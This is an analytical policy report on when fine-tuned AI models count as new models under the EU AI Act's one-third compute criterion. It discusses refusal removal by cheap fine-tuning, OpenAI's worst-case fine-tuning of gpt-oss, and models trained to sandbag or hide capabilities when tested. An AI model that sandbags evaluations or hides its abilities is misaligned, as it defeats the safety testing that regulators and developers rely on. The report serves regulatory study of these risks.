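Teaching a model 8,000 facts takes very little compute. If a question and answer take 30 tokens, 50 passes through all 16,000 examples come to 24 million tokens, less than two millionths of the 15 trillion in the earlier worked example. It is therefore too strong to conclude that fine-tuning can't teach facts. But Kaplan and colleagues measured learning on the same questions they had used in training. A model that can repeat an answer may not be able to use the fact in a diagnosis or a legal argument, and teaching it to do so probably takes many more varied examples.

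### Losses outside the field

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and school science. The fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on these tests after training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, but only 41.4% after training on the much smaller set of programming questions, so a smaller run can cause more forgetting. Training on mathematical web pages, which contain a lot of ordinary English, caused the least forgetting.

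LoRA preserved more of the original abilities but learned less. After the 20 billion tokens of code, a LoRA model with a high rank of 256 averaged 61.7% on the tests of forgetting, 7 points above full fine-tuning. It scored 22.4% on HumanEval, roughly what full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion tokens. LoRA therefore needed five times as many tokens to reach that score, and about four times the compute, based on the earlier estimate that rank 256 uses 79% as much compute per token. When trained on the question-and-answer sets, high-rank LoRA could match full fine-tuning.

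LoRA was almost as good as full fine-tuning at removing refusals in tests by Hossain and colleagues, but it falls behind when a model must learn from billions of tokens from a new field. This fits the difference between eliciting abilities a model already has and adding new ones. LoRA may also offer only limited protection against forgetting. When Kaplan and colleagues tried it at several ranks, accuracy on old facts ended close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

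Training a model in one field doesn't always weaken its other abilities. DeepSeekMath scored 12 points higher on MMLU than the unfinished version of DeepSeek's code model that it started from, and the same or slightly higher on two programming tests. A fifth of its training text was code. The finished code model, which went through a final phase of training, scored 8 points higher than DeepSeekMath on one of the programming tests. Whether DeepSeekMath got worse at programming therefore depends on which version of the code model it is compared with.

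### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they removed the model's refusals and then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. That is a substantial budget, since a million dollars at two dollars per GPU-hour would buy 500,000 hours, or 18% of the chip time that DeepSeek used for V3.

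They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In biology, the training raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, but about the same as o3 on average in tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation. It scored about the same as the open-weight models or slightly higher. In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI expects a significant increase in the risk of severe harm.

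An experiment like this shows that the model can do at least this much after fine-tuning. Treating the result as a maximum requires a reason to think a better attempt wouldn't get much further, and Wallace and colleagues have some. Few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods, and in cybersecurity several alternative methods added no more than four points. The model mostly failed there because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on that kind of work.

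They also list reasons a stronger attempt might succeed. Their training sets were fairly small and left out some important skills, and they gave the model only simple tools. Methods also improve, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. The company had an interest in being able to release the model, though it published results that outsiders can compare with their own.

The comparison with other open-weight models is better supported than the estimate of maximum capability. Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This makes it more likely that releasing gpt-oss added little to what was already available in August 2025, but it doesn't show how capable any of these models could become.

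The experiment also relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which is poorly suited to supplying missing knowledge. OpenAI had removed some biology text from the pretraining data, and Wallace and colleagues accept that restoring it through continued pretraining might help an attacker. They doubt that this would bring quick gains, because o4-mini, a similar model without the same reduction, did no better in biology. But they did not try continued pretraining at anything near Code Llama's scale, so the effect of such a run on gpt-oss is unknown.

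## The case for a one-third compute trigger, premise by premise

An organisation that uses more than a third of a model's original training compute to modify it will usually change it a good deal, so exceeding the European Commission's one-third threshold is a fairly good sign of a substantial change. Staying below the threshold is weak evidence that a model has changed little, because much smaller runs can also change a model greatly. The best argument for the criterion is administrative, since it determines who has to document a model and exempts tens of thousands of small modifiers.

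### What the guidelines require

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Paragraphs 60 to 71 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) base the answer on whether the modification leads to a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Generality is the range of tasks a model can do, and systemic risk is large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Commission cites its guide to EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type.

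Many modifiers would find that test hard to apply, so the Commission adds the compute criterion as an indicator. It expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original compute to bring a significant change, and it connects that expectation to the duties that follow. Authorities and companies that build on the model may need to know what has changed. That much training has probably involved a lot of data, which raises copyright questions. If the original model had systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how the risk would change. The Commission offers no calculation or experiment to justify setting the threshold at a third rather than a fifth or a half.

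A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its modification. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data cover only the data it used for the modification. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from documenting the model and appointing a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training data summary.

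If the original model has systemic-risk status and the modifier crosses the threshold, the Commission presumes that the new version also matches the most advanced models, so the status carries over. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The modifier can argue that its version lacks such capabilities, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission says that the documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification, but it does not say the same of these safety duties.

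The one-third trigger applies only to organisations other than the model's original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, points out that further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it takes. Another company that carried out the same run could become a provider. The criterion therefore determines when a second organisation becomes responsible for a model, more than whether the model is new.

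### An indicator or a condition?

The guidelines call the criterion "indicative" and say that each case needs its own assessment. The European Commission's FAQ also says that cases need individual assessment, but it words the rule more firmly, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

Outside readers also interpret the rule differently. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, treats it as a presumption. Under this reading, a run above the one-third threshold generally counts as a significant change, and other cases remain open. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a news report on the guidelines, says the rules cover modifiers only above that threshold.

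The difference matters to someone who removes the refusals from a model with systemic risk. Removing them could well change the systemic risk significantly, which would satisfy the underlying test. But under the FAQ's wording, the modifier is exempt because the fine-tuning run used so little compute.

The guidelines also use a compute threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to decide which models are general-purpose. They state that there are exceptions in both directions, so a model below that threshold can still qualify. They contain no such statement about modifiers, which gives the FAQ's reading some support. But the word "indicative" and the underlying test both suggest that a small run could count. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

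The European Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology and the market change, but it does not seem to have revised them yet. Its web page for the guidelines gives their publication date as 18 July 2025 and lists no later version. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a mistake because it is exactly a year later.

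The Commission is not known to have applied the criterion to a modifier. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to an article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' notes. The office asked about the security, outside testing and monitoring of advanced models, and it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and missing summaries of training data. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the rules for the fining procedure were still a draft in October.

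Anyone who uses the criterion to decide who is responsible, and who isn't, relies on four claims:

1. A run above a third of the original compute changes the model significantly.
2. A smaller run does not, or the original provider can foresee its effects.
3. A relative threshold treats different base models equally.
4. Modifiers can easily work out in advance whether they will cross it.

### Large runs usually change a model

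A large run could achieve very little. Suppose a company takes the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier worked example, which its developer pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, and trains it on another 5.1 trillion tokens of similar web text. The compute fraction is 34%, so the company meets the criterion.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use a published scaling law that gives a rough idea of the gain. On their reading of it, a model's prediction error falls with training compute as follows:

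new error ÷ old error = (1 + compute fraction)^−0.15

With a fraction of 0.34, the error falls by about 4%. On the earlier hypothetical benchmark, where ten times as much pretraining adds 10 points, the run would add 1.3 points. That may be an overestimate, because the scaling law assumes that developers enlarge the model as they add data, and this company has not. By definition, the run is equivalent to multiplying the original pretraining compute by about 1.34. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied were equivalent to multiplying it by more than five, and they usually used far less compute.

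A training run can change a model without improving it. When Shao and colleagues trained a small model on MathPile, for example, its Chinese mathematics got worse and its English mathematics barely changed. A company that trains a model further on its original mixture of text would probably avoid even that kind of change.

In practice, hardly anyone would pay for such a run. At 400 trillion operations per second and two dollars an hour for each GPU, training on 5.1 trillion tokens would cost about $340,000. Organisations that spend this much choose their data and methods to make a difference. The claim is therefore a reasonable generalisation about the people who carry out large runs, even though using that much compute doesn't guarantee a difference.

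The programming company Cursor provides the clearest real example. In March 2026 it released a coding model, Composer 2, and then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base, or nine times the threshold. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts the company's share at 85% for the next version, which started from the same Kimi checkpoint:

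85 ÷ 15 = 5.7 times the compute of the base, or 17 times the threshold

Cursor does not explain how it counts compute, and reinforcement learning makes compute hard to count. But the fraction would stay above a third as long as at least 6% of Cursor's own compute counted towards it.

The extra training seems to have improved performance substantially. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with 61.7% for Composer 2. On Cursor's own programming test, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, compared with 52.2% for Composer 2. Cursor reported these figures, which compare two Kimi derivatives with each other rather than with Kimi itself.

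### Small runs can change a model too

The Commission argues that modifications above the one-third compute threshold bring significant change. It never argues that smaller ones don't, and that claim doesn't follow from the first. Even if every modification above the threshold brings significant change, some smaller ones could too.

The FAQ nonetheless uses the threshold to reassure most developers that the provider duties won't apply to them. To justify this reassurance on grounds of risk, the Commission would need to show either that smaller runs have little effect or that the original provider can foresee their effects. The evidence does not support the first claim.

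| Change | Compute fraction | Compared with one third |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering a deliberately hidden ability with one demonstration (illustrative) | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 50 million times less |
| Removing refusals from Llama 3 8B | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | Over 5 million times less |
| Raising competition mathematics scores with 1,000 worked examples (s1-32B) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 95,000 times less |
| Restoring prediction of medical text after filtering | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 67,000 times less |
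| Raising Llama 2 7B's programming score with questions and answers | 0.03% | 1,100 times less |
| Restoring prediction of viral proteins after filtering | Up to 0.44% | At least 76 times less |
| Training R1-Zero to reason | About 0.5%, or 3.6% of chip time | 67 or 9 times less |
| Improving mathematics and science (Minerva) | About 10% | 3 times less |
| Extending reasoning training (Olmo 3.1 Think) | 11% of chip time | 3 times less |
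| Specialising in code (Code Llama, up to 34 billion parameters) | 25% | 1.3 times less |
| Specialising in code (Code Llama, 70 billion parameters) | 50% | 1.5 times more |
| Composer 2 | About 300% | 9 times more |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | 17 times more |

The fractions come from different measures (operations, tokens and chip time), but that can't explain gaps of this size. A small fraction isn't always enough, since the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data still resisted fine-tuning after a run of 0.055%. But only Code Llama 70B and the two Composer models in the table exceed a third. The criterion would not have applied to Code Llama 70B, because Meta made both it and Llama 2, so it could apply only to the Composer models.

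A lower threshold would not help much. Pistillo and Villalobos propose 15%, in a paper mainly about American rules. To separate ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining, they look for the smallest run that would detectably improve a model's general capabilities. They estimate that an error has to fall by about 2% to stand out from random variation. Under their scaling law, that takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up. But a detectable change may still be too small to concern a regulator. They also cite an exception, in which changing a model's training objective drastically improved its performance using between 0.1% and 1% of the pretraining compute. In the table, a 15% threshold would change the status of only the smaller Code Llama models.

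No compute threshold could catch the removal of refusals without also catching harmless fine-tuning. As a fraction of the original model's training compute, the harmless 1,000-example run in the earlier worked example was about five times as large as the five-minute run that removed Llama 3's refusals.

The remaining question is what the original provider can foresee. The argument that it can foresee the removal of refusals is fairly strong, because removing them takes so little compute and is so well known that a developer releasing open weights should expect it. The developer can also test a version without refusals before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

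Other changes are harder to foresee because they may depend on data or training methods that don't exist yet. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, judge that original developers probably can't predict or mitigate the risks from every possible modification. Modifiers may also know too little about the underlying model to identify the risks they have created. Even if a developer predicts a risk correctly, it can't recall weights it has released.

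Only providers of models with systemic risk have a duty to assess such risks. If fine-tuning removes an ordinary model's refusals, the original provider had no duty under these rules to foresee this, and the modifier isn't a provider at all under the FAQ's interpretation. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models then make nobody responsible for checking the modified model.

A related gap exists just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose an outside company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model that took 8 × 10²⁴ to train. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, enough for the law to presume systemic risk. But the original provider's model is still below the threshold, and the modifier hasn't met the one-third criterion because it added only 31% of the original training compute. Under the proposal from Pistillo and Villalobos, compute from a run this large would count.

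Small runs can also add up. If one company modifies a model using 20% of the model's training compute, and another then uses 20% of the new total, the final model has had 44% more training compute than the original, though neither company has exceeded a third. Pistillo and Villalobos apply their threshold to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate", but the Commission does not say whether successive modifications count together. Cursor retrains Composer on its users' interactions and ships an improved version several times a day, so it isn't clear where one modification ends and the next begins.

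### Equal treatment covers size but not length of training

A fixed limit in FLOP would let people who modify large models train on much less data than people who modify small ones. Setting the limit as a fraction of the original model's training compute removes that disadvantage, and the Commission's reasoning on this point is sound.

However, the ratio still depends on how long the original developer trained the model. Most versions of Code Llama are Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, which is 25% of Llama 2's pretraining. The same 500 billion tokens would be 50% of pretraining for a model pretrained on 1 trillion tokens and 3.3% for one pretrained on 15 trillion. If the three models were the same size, a company could train each of them on this data and become a provider of only the one pretrained on 1 trillion tokens.

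A good reply to this objection is that training has diminishing returns, so another 500 billion tokens should change a model less if it has already seen 15 trillion. Under the scaling law above, those tokens would reduce the lightly trained model's prediction error by 5.9% and the heavily trained model's by 0.5%. If the new text resembles the old, equal fractional increases in training should bring roughly equal proportional gains, so a ratio is the right measure.

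The reply doesn't cover fine-tuning with a specific aim. When pretraining was longer, Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed no more tokens to catch up on medical text, and Shen and colleagues' models gained more from extra reinforcement learning. In such cases, longer pretraining makes the fine-tuning run a smaller fraction of pretraining compute without making it less effective.

So a relative threshold works better for further general training, which few outsiders do on this scale, than for the targeted fine-tuning that most of them do. It also favours modifiers who start from heavily trained models, because a specialist run of a fixed size falls further below the threshold as developers pretrain on more text. The Commission nevertheless expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute, and Cursor's models fit that prediction.

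### Modifiers may not know the original compute

According to the Act's recitals, training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, including allocating compute upfront, so providers can know before they finish whether they will cross a threshold. This is plausible for a company that has to reserve thousands of chips. It is less certain for reinforcement learning, where a developer may continue for as long as scores keep rising. Whether a run crosses the threshold may also depend on whether discarded rollouts count toward its compute.

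A modifier also needs to know how much compute the original developer used, which developers don't always publish. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (3.3 × 10²⁴) for a base model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

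These fallback thresholds can be much stricter than a third of the true figure. If a model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, for example, the calculation is

(3.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ (5 × 10²⁶) = 0.0067, or 0.67%

A modifier who knew the true figure could use 50 times as much compute before becoming a provider. The table shows how the effective threshold varies with the base model.

| Base model | Compute used to train it | Fallback threshold | Effective fraction |
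|---|---|---|---|
| The 8-billion-parameter model in the worked example | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 4.6% |
| A model just below the systemic-risk threshold | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 0.37% |
| A model just above it | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| A much larger model | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.67% |

The fallback threshold rises a hundredfold when the base model enters the systemic-risk category. A modifier can therefore put far more compute into a slightly more powerful model before becoming its provider, which is hard to justify on grounds of risk. A developer can also make the rule much stricter for everyone who builds on its model by keeping its compute secret, with no downside for itself.

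These oddities probably won't affect many people. Anyone who can defensibly estimate the original model's compute uses a third of that estimate instead. This is often possible for open-weight models, because the parameter count is public and the developer has often announced the number of training tokens. The original compute is more likely to be unknown when a company fine-tunes a closed model on the developer's servers. But the developer still holds the weights, and the Commission says that control of the weights may help determine whether the developer or the company is the modifier. Most users couldn't reach even the strict threshold for the largest models. At 400 trillion operations per second, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take one chip 2.3 million hours and cost about $4.6 million.

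Most modifiers can therefore easily tell in advance that they will stay below the threshold, because their runs are so small that no reasonable estimate would come near it. Only the few organisations near the threshold face uncertainty, and they are better able to keep records and get advice.

### The case for sparing small modifiers

Pistillo and Villalobos report that by the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama alone. If everyone who made one became a provider, students and small firms would have to write copyright policies and publish summaries of their training data, and the AI Office would have to supervise them. Williams and colleagues warn that regulating such a large and varied group directly may be impractical, could stifle innovation, and would burden small organisations most.

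The strongest defence of the criterion is that it solves this problem with little effort. On this view, it only needs to find the few organisations that have done enough work for separate documentation to be worthwhile, and doesn't have to detect every important change. A small modifier needs only one division to check that it is exempt, and doesn't have to test the model's capabilities.

The link between compute and data supports this defence. In continued pretraining, more compute usually means more text, which is likely to include more copyrighted work. A compute threshold is therefore a sensible way to decide who should have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training data. The threshold is less suited to reinforcement learning, which can use a great deal of compute on text the model itself generates.

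Composer 2 shows why documentation might be worth requiring. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor did not disclose the Kimi base at launch and a co-founder later called this "a miss". If the model falls within the AI Act, the provider duties would require Cursor to describe its modifications to companies that build the model into their own products and, on request, to the authorities. The public might still not have learned about Kimi, because only the summary of training data has to be public.

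The defence is much weaker for models with systemic risk. A modifier above the threshold takes on safety duties as well as paperwork. Under the FAQ's interpretation, a modifier below it has neither, even if it removes all of the model's refusals. Sparing small firms paperwork is a good reason to exempt them from documentation, but it doesn't show that their models are safe. The exemption is limited, though, because the guidelines don't affect other EU laws, including liability laws, and a company that builds a model into a product may have separate duties under the AI Act.

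### How California counted fine-tuning

SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024, used a fixed compute threshold instead of a ratio. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version of such a model became a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. With less fine-tuning, it was only a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies.

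For the smallest covered model, this threshold was 30% of the original compute, close to the Commission's third. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, it was only 6%. The bill would therefore have applied to more of the people who modified the largest models. But it apparently did not count fine-tuning if the base model was not already covered. Someone could have added 5 × 10²⁵ operations to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵, for a total above 10²⁶, without creating a covered model.

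The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether a threshold should depend on cost and the number of computations at all, or whether regulators should evaluate a system's actual risks instead.

SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Counting all of this compute closes the gap in SB 1047, and a similar rule would catch the model that crossed 10²⁵ FLOP with a 31% modification. But the total alone doesn't show how much the modifier contributed. A base model above 10²⁶ operations would still be above the threshold after five minutes of fine-tuning, so a law of this kind also has to specify how much of the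 work someone must have done to count as the developer.

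## Other ways to decide when a derivative is a new model

A compute threshold is easy to apply but reveals little about what a modification did. Regulators could instead compare how the two models behave, require modifiers to assess new risks, or consider the kind of change, such as whether someone removed the safeguards. They could also require the original developer to test modified versions before release, which would make it less important whether a derivative counts as new. Tests of ability are especially unlikely to distinguish a model that has lost only its refusals from the original, because the two have almost exactly the same abilities.

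### Comparing capability profiles

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, accept that there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They suggest measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed, and describe two ways to do it.

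One way is to compare capability profiles. A profile gives a model a level in each of four broad areas, based on how difficult the questions can get before it starts to fail. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* lists the areas as attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Regulators would add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

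distance = sum of |level after − level before| over the four areas

Suppose a model starts at level 3 in every area. Fine-tuning raises it to 4.1 in quantitative reasoning, 3.2 in conceptualisation and 3.1 in comprehension. The distance is 1.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.4, so the derivative would count as new if regulators set the threshold at 1.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered using only the largest single difference (1.1 here), but preferred the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up. If a second run raised quantitative reasoning by another 0.6, the distance from the original would be 2.0. If regulators always compared the result with the original model, a company couldn't stay below the threshold by splitting a large modification into small ones. The Commission's compute guidelines leave this open, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out.

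Because losses of capability count as much as gains, a short, badly executed fine-tuning run could make a model "new" by damaging it. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. Counting losses is reasonable for documentation, since a company that builds on the derivative needs to know that it has got worse, but a loss of capability is a poor reason to impose safety duties.

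### Comparing individual answers with CAPA

Two models with the same profile can still answer individual questions differently. The other approach measures this with CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probability agreement. Both models take the same multiple-choice test, and the tester records the probability that each model gives to every option. The formula is

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

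Observed agreement is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the chance of a match between two unrelated models that were equally accurate. For example, if both models give the right answer an average probability of 76% on questions with four options, the expected agreement is

0.76² + (0.24² ÷ 3) ≈ 0.60

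The first term covers matches on the right answer. The second covers matches on one of the three wrong answers. If the observed agreement is 0.80, then

CAPA = (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.5

The models are therefore halfway between chance agreement and perfect agreement. Adjusting for chance matters because two very accurate models agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common. CAPA also distinguishes between models that make the same mistake and models that make different ones.

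An exact copy of a model can get the same CAPA score as an unrelated model, because CAPA reaches 1 only if both models are completely certain. If a model always gives 70% to the right option and 10% to each of the other three, its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The expected agreement is 0.7² + (0.3² ÷ 3), which is also 0.52, so CAPA is zero. Regulators would have to compare the derivative's score with the score the original gets against itself. Alternatively, they could use a simpler version that treats each model's chosen answer as certain, although Pacchiardi and colleagues report that this predicts later behaviour less well.

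CAPA and capability profiles can also give opposite results. If a model answered every easy question as before but improved sharply on the hardest ones, its profile would change more than its overall agreement. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can do. They accept that a profile would miss improvements on only a few tasks. CAPA can detect narrow changes, but only in subjects the chosen questions cover.

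### When only the refusals have gone

Both measures would probably miss the removal of refusals. Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiment on such a model, but in the experiments described earlier, models without refusals scored about the same as the originals on multiple-choice tests, so their capability profiles would probably barely change.

CAPA might miss the change even on dangerous questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend using only the probabilities of the option labels, such as A or B, and rescaling them to add up to 100%. Suppose the original model gives a 90% probability to starting a refusal, 7% to A and 1% each to B, C and D. The altered model never refuses and gives 70% to A and 10% to each of the others. After rescaling, the two models have identical probabilities, because the calculation discards the probability of refusal, which is the only thing that changed.

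Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and therefore its risks, may change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of propensities but leave the details to later work. For refusals, the profile would naturally include the share of harmful requests that each model complies with. Other behaviours need their own tests. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample record of a model that recommended urgent medical care in 29.0% of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. A company offering medical advice would want to know about this drop even if the model's general abilities had not changed.

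A modifier could also train a derivative to hide its new capabilities. In the sandbagging contest described earlier, investigators misidentified most of the models even with access to their internal activity. Keeping some test questions secret would help against a derivative trained to give the original model's answers, but not against one that underperforms whenever it recognises a test.

### Using compute to predict a change in behaviour

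Pacchiardi and colleagues expect behavioural testing to be moderately burdensome, and a modifier can only do it after training. They therefore consider whether compute, cost or the amount of data could stand in for it, but say nobody can assume this without experiments. They propose taking one common method, such as supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, varying the compute and data across several base models, and measuring how much each model's behavioural profile changes. If compute predicted the change well enough, regulators could work out how much compute corresponds to their chosen behavioural threshold.

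Compute alone would probably predict changes in capability poorly, because the choice of training text made such a difference in Shao and colleagues' experiments. It also can't predict the effect of some modifications, such as quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory and can make a model less capable without any training.

Pacchiardi and colleagues call where to set the threshold mostly a policy choice, and even good experiments wouldn't settle it. They suggest that regulators look at how many altered models each possible threshold would cover. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI used by American government agencies. An update would normally require extra procedure if it moved measured outcomes by more than a preset amount. It might also require extra procedure if it left the overall results unchanged but altered the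 factors behind individual decisions.

### Adding a risk assessment to the compute threshold

Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a legal test with two parts, either of which would normally be enough to make a modifier the provider. The first is the one-third criterion as it stood in the Commission's draft. The second is a "consequence scan", in which the modifier works through how the change could harm the people it affects. It is based on an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. A modifier that finds a major new risk in the scan becomes a provider, however little compute it has used.

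This is close to how the EU treats other products. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a modification to machinery is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, and Hacker and Holweg extend it to general-purpose models. The extension isn't straightforward because part of the rule depends on the system's intended purpose, and as Pacchiardi and colleagues observe, a general-purpose model doesn't have one.

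Under the hybrid test, someone who removes a model's refusals by changing its weights would normally become a provider. A company would too if its fine-tuning data included news reports that led the model to accuse a real person of a crime. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data generally wouldn't make a company a provider. The test can also apply without any training. Connecting a model to the files of a nuclear oversight agency could make someone a provider, though connecting it to an ordinary company archive rarely would.

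Under Hacker and Holweg's proposal, a significant change in any risk relevant to the AI Act would trigger the basic provider duties, but only a change in systemic risk would trigger the additional safety duties.

This approach can miss changes that nobody expects. Hacker and Holweg cite emergent misalignment as a reason not to assume that small runs are harmless. However, a company that trained a model on insecure code would probably list insecure code as the risk, because it would have had little reason to predict troubling answers to unrelated questions. Somebody has to test the model to find that kind of change.

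They recommend testing in addition to the scan. The original developer would test the base model, the modifier would repeat the same tests on the derivative, and any difference could be attributed to the modification. They also suggest a voluntary repository of original models, so that the base remains available for comparison. Adding tests would catch more than the scan alone, but it would cost more and could still miss changes that the chosen tests don't measure.

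The scan would be a new task for every modifier, including the students and small firms that the one-third criterion exempts, although Hacker and Holweg would let small firms rely on templates and codes of conduct. A bigger problem is that modifiers would assess themselves and have a strong reason to find no major risk. On Hacker and Holweg's reading of EU law, a modifier that becomes a provider also becomes a manufacturer under the revised product liability rules, and may have to pay for injuries that a defect causes. Because "major risk" is vague, a modifier could write a superficial scan and claim that it acted in good faith.

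### Looking at the type of change

Williams and colleagues want a trigger that tracks risk well, is easy to measure and hard to game, and doesn't cover too many people. None of the 15 triggers they assess has all of these qualities.

One of the simplest tests is whether the modifier changed the model's weights. Anyone with both files can check this in minutes. This test would cover a five-minute run to remove refusals, but it would also cover every harmless run that gives a chatbot a house style, so tens of thousands of small modifiers would face paperwork.

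A modifier could avoid the rule by not changing the weights. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a business using a high-risk system might steer it with prompts instead of fine-tuning, then argue that it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same. Some methods that recover hidden abilities also work while the model is running, without changing its weights.

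Such cases depend on where the model ends and the surrounding software begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* proposes that the model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that the system includes everything else, such as the interface. This distinction can determine who is responsible. In a Chinese case the paper describes, a court convicted the developers of a chatbot application over obscene material and did not blame the underlying model, because parts of the application had led the model to produce the material.

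Narrower triggers cover fewer harmless changes but have other gaps. The table builds on the assessment by Williams and colleagues and adds some examples of how a modifier might avoid each trigger.

| Trigger | Would cover | Would miss | Cost to apply | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of fine-tuning data | Most continued pretraining | Short runs that remove refusals | Low | Stop just below the limit |
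| Data about weapons | Training on dangerous biology or chemistry | Refusals removed with unrelated examples | High, because ordinary biology overlaps with dangerous biology | Describe the data as general science |
| Large gain on benchmarks | Strong improvements in reasoning | Refusals removed | Testing after each modification | Make the model underperform on the tests |
| Higher cost per answer | Reasoning models that write long answers | Gains that leave answers the same length | Low, but known only after training | Limit the length of answers at release |

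Williams and colleagues favour a combination of criteria centred on safeguards, which would apply only if the original model was already regulated. A modifier would then have duties if it had significantly altered the safeguards, "either intentionally or knowingly". It would also have duties if it had another reason to believe that the modification could have made the risk unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer, a large gain in a dangerous field, or heavy use of compute.

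They suggest that the compute figure might initially be 10% of the threshold that brings an original model under regulation, or 10²⁴ FLOP for a threshold of 10²⁵. At the speed and price assumed earlier, a run that size would cost about $1.4 million, so few modifiers would reach it.

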